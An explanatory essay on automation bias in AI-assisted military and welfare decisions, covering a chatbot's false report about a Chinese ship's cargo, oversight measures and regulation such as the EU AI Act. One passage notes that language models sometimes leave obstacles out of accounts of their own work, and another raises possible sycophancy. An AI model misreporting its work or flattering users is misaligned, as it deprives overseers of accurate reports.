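1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it.
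2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.
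5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is an opinion about what China would have done. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* more cautiously says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

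The chatbot's conclusion should have seemed doubtful even without a check. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even if a tool were fairly reliable, most of the ships it named would be innocent. But the intelligence from Hawaii may have given the analyst a good reason to suspect this ship. Iran's nuclear programme was also a stated reason for the war, so an analyst might have been looking for this kind of cargo.

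### How a standard format made the claim convincing

Military decision-makers are used to treating a standard intelligence report as reliable. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials treated this one as regular intelligence. Decision-makers trust the format because it normally takes work to produce. An analyst who has to write out where each fact came from may notice that one of them has no good source, so readers can take the finished report as a sign that someone has gone through its sources.

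AI can produce a report without the work of writing it by hand. Suppose analysts have 100 claims, of which 80 are sound. If writing the reports by hand leads them to drop 16 of the 20 unsound claims, readers receive 84 reports, 95% of them sound. If AI turns every claim into a report, readers receive 100, 80% of them sound. The false reports increase from four to 20 but look as professional as before, so readers who learned to trust the format when analysts wrote by hand will trust it too much.

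Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted a chatbot's answer without checking it, but not the officials who received the report, if they learned only later that a chatbot had helped to write it. In that case, they were trusting what they took to be a colleague's work, and warning them about over-reliance on AI would not have helped unless someone had also told them which reports AI had produced.

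Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see its sources. The chatbot had also combined two kinds of intelligence, which could have looked like independent confirmation even though both had passed through the same faulty interpretation.

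Other military uses of AI could hide sources in a similar way. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Air Force special operations troops used AI bots during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a secret version within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators. Lowering the classification of intelligence usually involves removing details that would reveal how it was obtained. The operators get the intelligence sooner but have less information for judging it. No one has reported an error from this practice.

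### Would removing one failure have kept the aircraft on the ground?

Here the outcome to explain is that forces prepared to board the ship, since the boarding itself never happened.

| Failure | Kind of bias | Would removing it alone probably have prevented the preparations? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | Model | Yes, unless the analyst would have made the same mistake |
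| The analyst did not catch the error | Cognitive | Probably |
| AI put the claim in the standard format | System | Possibly |
| The military had no common rule for verifying AI output | System | Possibly, if people had followed the rule |
| Commanders began preparing before anyone checked the source | System | Yes |

One mistake does not show that the chatbot was biased in the strict sense of leaning in one direction. It may have misread an ambiguous entry by chance. It would be biased if it tended to find weapons when a military analyst asked about suspicious cargo, as a sycophantic model might. No source has reported a fault in the intelligence given to the chatbot, so data bias is not in the table.

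The analyst probably could have caught the error by checking the underlying information, since that is how more experienced analysts found it, according to The Indian Express. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly and that younger analysts may trust it more readily. Both factors could have contributed, though CNN did not report the analyst's age or deadline.

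The missing check is a likelier cause of the failure than the report's format. A plain message saying that a chatbot thought the ship was carrying nuclear components would probably have prompted questions at once, but an analyst who believed the claim could have written a standard report by hand, and commanders would have had the same reason to believe it. A common verification rule might have required the check, but officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools under different instructions. In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people used the department's own service, GenAI.mil, within five months.

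The way each decision reached the people in charge may explain why someone checked the ship but nobody effectively checked the school. Boarding a Chinese vessel was a single, unusual operation with an obvious risk of escalation, and organising it took long enough for officials to have second thoughts. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, and its label made it look routine.

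### What remains unknown

In May, Cooper promised transparency about Minab, but Bloomberg's sources said in September that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon appears not to have released it since. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role Maven had in identifying the school, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the inquiry continued.

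Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the record for this site had a warning on it, who saw any such warning, or which of Maven's functions handled the site. They also don't know whether any lawyer reviewed the target or, if so, what the lawyer saw. Sputnik reports that Iran has begun legal action over the strike, in the US and four European countries, and these cases may eventually make some of this evidence public.

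Even less is known about the ship. CNN could not determine what it was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter little. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the answer may have included caveats that were lost when AI rewrote the findings as a report. It is also unclear what first made officials re-examine the report.

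One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Journalists learned of this error from people who knew it had been caught. If AI has produced a false report that nobody checked, the officials who acted on it may still believe it.

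## Which measures reduce bias in joint decisions?

A measure helps only if it acts on the bias that causes the errors. Teaching the caseworker about automation bias would not have corrected the payroll record that caused the cleaner to lose her rent support. Measures for individual users are much easier to test in a laboratory than measures for databases or whole organisations, so a measure with little evidence behind it may still work well.

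### Measures for the people who decide

Warning people that an AI system can be wrong does little by itself. The students in the 1999 flight experiment knew that the aid could make mistakes, and still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Training probably works better if it teaches where a particular system fails, which the Patriot crews' training did not do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Many participants checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, though this reflects their impressions and not a count of the errors they caught. Such training takes staff time, and an office must repeat it whenever a model update changes where the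 system fails.

Feedback on outcomes lets people learn when to trust the system. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who received immediate feedback and payment for right answers rejected the assistant's wrong answers about twice as often. In the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, feedback was associated with higher synergy mainly when the AI also explained its answers, though the evidence is tentative. In three studies with detailed records, participants gradually learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, but only when the cases contained useful clues.

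Offices seldom learn the right answer quickly, so to give caseworkers feedback they would have to investigate a random sample of decisions. If a caseworker decides 60 claims a day and an investigator rechecks three of them with half-hour phone calls, feedback for that caseworker takes an hour and a half of the investigator's day. Feedback that takes less work can make bias worse. If the office tells caseworkers whenever a claim they paid turns out to be fraudulent, but never finds out which refused claimants were honest, caseworkers would learn only to refuse more claims.

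Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's prevents anchoring on its score. It also lets the organisation measure how much the AI's advice changes people's judgements. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to make people think before using an AI's suggestion: answering first, waiting for the suggestion, or having to ask for it. Participants in these conditions relied on wrong suggestions less than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

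Answering first also has drawbacks. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data often kept a wrong diagnosis once they had committed to it, and answering first did not stop people from adopting a face classifier's bias. It also requires staff to judge each case twice.

Prompts meant to make people deliberate can backfire if only one answer requires extra work. The workers checking greenhouse gas figures accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correct figure for each suggestion they rejected. An office that requires a written reason for overriding a flag should therefore require one for upholding it too. If each reason takes three minutes, a caseworker with 60 claims a day will spend three hours writing reasons, and may start pasting in the same sentence.

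### Measures for data and models

A date on every record helps people judge how far to trust it. Suppose 3% of the people in a payroll database change jobs each month. A record then has a 3% chance of being wrong after one month and a 31% chance after a year (1 − 0.97¹²). Staff can't see this difference if the screen shows only "employed". The office could also forbid refusals based on a record more than two months old until someone has checked it with the employer.

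Checking takes time, so an organisation should start with the records whose errors would do the most harm. Before the Iran war, American analysts left fixed buildings until last. According to Keating, the Maven software now does some of the checking, but outsiders cannot judge how well this works without knowing how many outdated records it misses.

Tests by subgroup can reveal a model's bias if the groups are large enough. Suppose a model wrongly flags a share *p*₁ of honest claimants in one group and *p*₂ in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs about

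*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

honest claimants from each group. For rates of 8% and 4%, *n* is about 550. For 6% and 4%, it is about 1,860, which may be more people than a small minority has in the whole caseload.

The office must also know who belongs to which group, and DWP lacked this information for most legally protected traits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended a legal permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The permission used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, and now also covers the organisations that use them, where strictly necessary. However, this creates a new store of sensitive data that officials could misuse, as the Dutch tax authority misused nationality data.

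Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had disappointing results. Radiologists who saw an AI's estimated probability for each condition were no more accurate on average, and the advice made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Berger and colleagues note that showing the AI's confidence did not produce synergy in the 2024 review of experiments either. It may be better to divide the work by sending uncertain cases to a person without showing the AI's score.

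For some military uses, nobody can check whether the stated uncertainty is right. In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) wants systems to show uncertainty but points out that predictions of an enemy's intentions may remain disputable after the fact. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available.

An AI assistant's report should also list what the assistant did not check. For the claimant whose bank statements would not open, the list would be "payslips: read; bank statements: could not open". The software should compile the list from its log of opened files, because language models sometimes leave out obstacles when they describe their own work. The list makes reports longer, and reviewers may ignore it if most cases have gaps. Warnings may also fail to change a decision, as when commanders reportedly approved strikes on Iran despite being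 warned that some records were old.

### Measures for organisations

Good evidence from real institutions supports giving reviewers independent information. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County and Colorado used what they knew about the allegation to correct or add to a risk score, though neither study measured the effect of that information separately. Obtaining independent information can take a lot of time. In the invented fraud office, a half-hour phone call for each of the 670 flagged files would take 335 hours.

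A cap on cases per reviewer helps ensure that reviewers have time to check each one. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. An office also needs a rule for cases that exceed the cap. If it caps reviews at 20 a day and the model flags 30 claims, it must hire staff, raise the threshold for flagging or decide what happens to the other ten. Refusing those ten by default would harm any honest claimants among them.

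Staff also need protection from blame when they override the software for good reasons. An office could promise not to discipline anyone who records their evidence for an override, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. This would reduce the unequal blame that pushes caseworkers towards refusal, though researchers have rarely tested such promises. It might also encourage bad overrides. Most of the bail judges in the American study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

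Logs can show whether overrides help if they record the person's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and, where possible, the true answer for each case. They must also include cases where people followed the advice, because an office that examines only overrides will miss automation bias. Logging may make staff feel watched, and the true answer will often be missing for claims the office refused.

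Planting known errors among the real cases, known as seeding, measures how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose a supervisor adds ten wrong flags to a reviewer's files, and the reviewer catches six of them and 12 real ones. The estimated number of real errors is

errors caught / share of planted errors caught = 12 / 0.6 = 20,

so the reviewer probably missed about eight. With only ten planted errors, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from two to 26. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to roughly five to 12.

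Seeding may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find particular objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports similarly project fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone must remove them before they affect anybody. Planting a false target in a live military operation would be too dangerous, but armed forces could do it in exercises.

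After serious harm, an organisation should review the whole decision, not only the last person's part in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. Some people correct single outputs in real time, others look for patterns over many cases and change the system, and others enforce rules and contracts. Robodebt's appeal tribunal corrected only single cases, so the averaging rule stayed in use.

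Such a review depends on records of how people and software reached the decision. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives the example of the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Investigators were able to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, but could not have done so if an AI system had proposed the target in a way that nobody could trace. Reviews are also slow, and institutions can keep them secret, as the Pentagon appears to have done so far with its report on Minab.

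### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets certain essential services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

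- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the law names as "automation bias";
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The benefit depends on how independent their information is, because two people who compare the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake. Governments can waive the rule for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in policing can lead to an arrest.

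Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the EU adopted it in July 2026.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | From 2 December 2027 |
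| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

These dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. But a European benefits office that already uses a high-risk model may have until 2030 to comply. The same amendment weakened the Act's rule on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

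The AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias mainly on the developer, who must enable users to remain aware of it. But the developer does not set the caseworker's ten-minute limit or decide what happens to undecided claims. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that focusing on developers does not adequately address bias caused by design and context, and that the duty is hard to enforce. Organisations that use a system have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

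Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector using a checklist might confirm that the screen displays a warning about automation bias. In an experiment, the inspector would give staff files containing recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they catch.

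### The American directive and the UN text

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and training for operators. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats told the UN in 2018 that the right level varies with the situation.

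The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for measures against unintended bias, including in data sets. The experts' final report, adopted on 5 September 2026, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But after objections from states including Russia and the United States, it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those properties would help an overseer judge whether to intervene and an investigator find out what went wrong.

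Delegates also argued over the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted it attached to both "judgment" and "control", but the later wording was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. States can therefore support the phrase while disagreeing about what it requires.

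In November, the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and left open whether it would be legally binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The directive and the UN text both concern weapons and contain little about software that proposes targets for people to approve, so stricter versions would probably not have prevented the Minab strike or the false report about the Chinese ship.

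### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can justify adopting a questionable algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when the check fails.

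Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, though they had information that many overseers lack. The claim that human oversight keeps software in use by making it seem legitimate is harder to test. Officials cite human involvement in their defence, as DWP did for its fraud model and Admiral Cooper did for American targeting, but this doesn't show that they would have given up the software without that defence.

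Gaube and colleagues reply that institutions should design oversight deliberately and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They accept much of the criticism, including that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They also cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, but they don't say what should happen then. Green argues that an agency should not adopt the tool in such cases.

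A test with a pass mark set in advance would partly satisfy both arguments. Suppose an office decides it must wrongly refuse no more than 1% of honest claimants, and its model wrongly flags 5% of them. Reviewers must then clear at least 80% of the false flags. If they clear only 50% in a trial with planted errors, the office would have to improve the review and test again, or stop using the model.

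### The same dispute about targeting

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions. People who rely on human approval tend to imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Petrov had good reason to doubt the warning, because the computer showed only a few missiles and a real first strike would probably have involved many more. An officer with a long list of plausible targets may have no similar clue that one of them is wrong.

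The essay in War on the Rocks accepts that existing oversight cannot keep up, but argues for redesigning it. It calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one team decides every target in turn on the day. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes per target, and staff prepared many of the first day's targets in Iran beforehand. The time available for each decision therefore depends as much on how many people review the targets, and how early they start, as on the number of strikes.

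The essay proposes that governments agree now on which judgements must stay human. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike on a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire might end the talks, and no algorithm can settle whether the strike is worth that risk. The essay also suggests using AI as a "red team" that challenges each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

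A red team could find a weakness that a hurried lawyer would miss, but only if it has independent information. A red team using the same database as the planners at Minab would probably have agreed with them. According to the essay, though, questioning an AI's reasoning can use up the time the AI saves, and software may already have determined which options a commander sees.

Armed forces could test these proposals in exercises before a war. Organisers could mislabel a school as a military building on a list of 1,000 targets, give some teams a red team and others more time or recent images, and count how many teams in each group remove the school.
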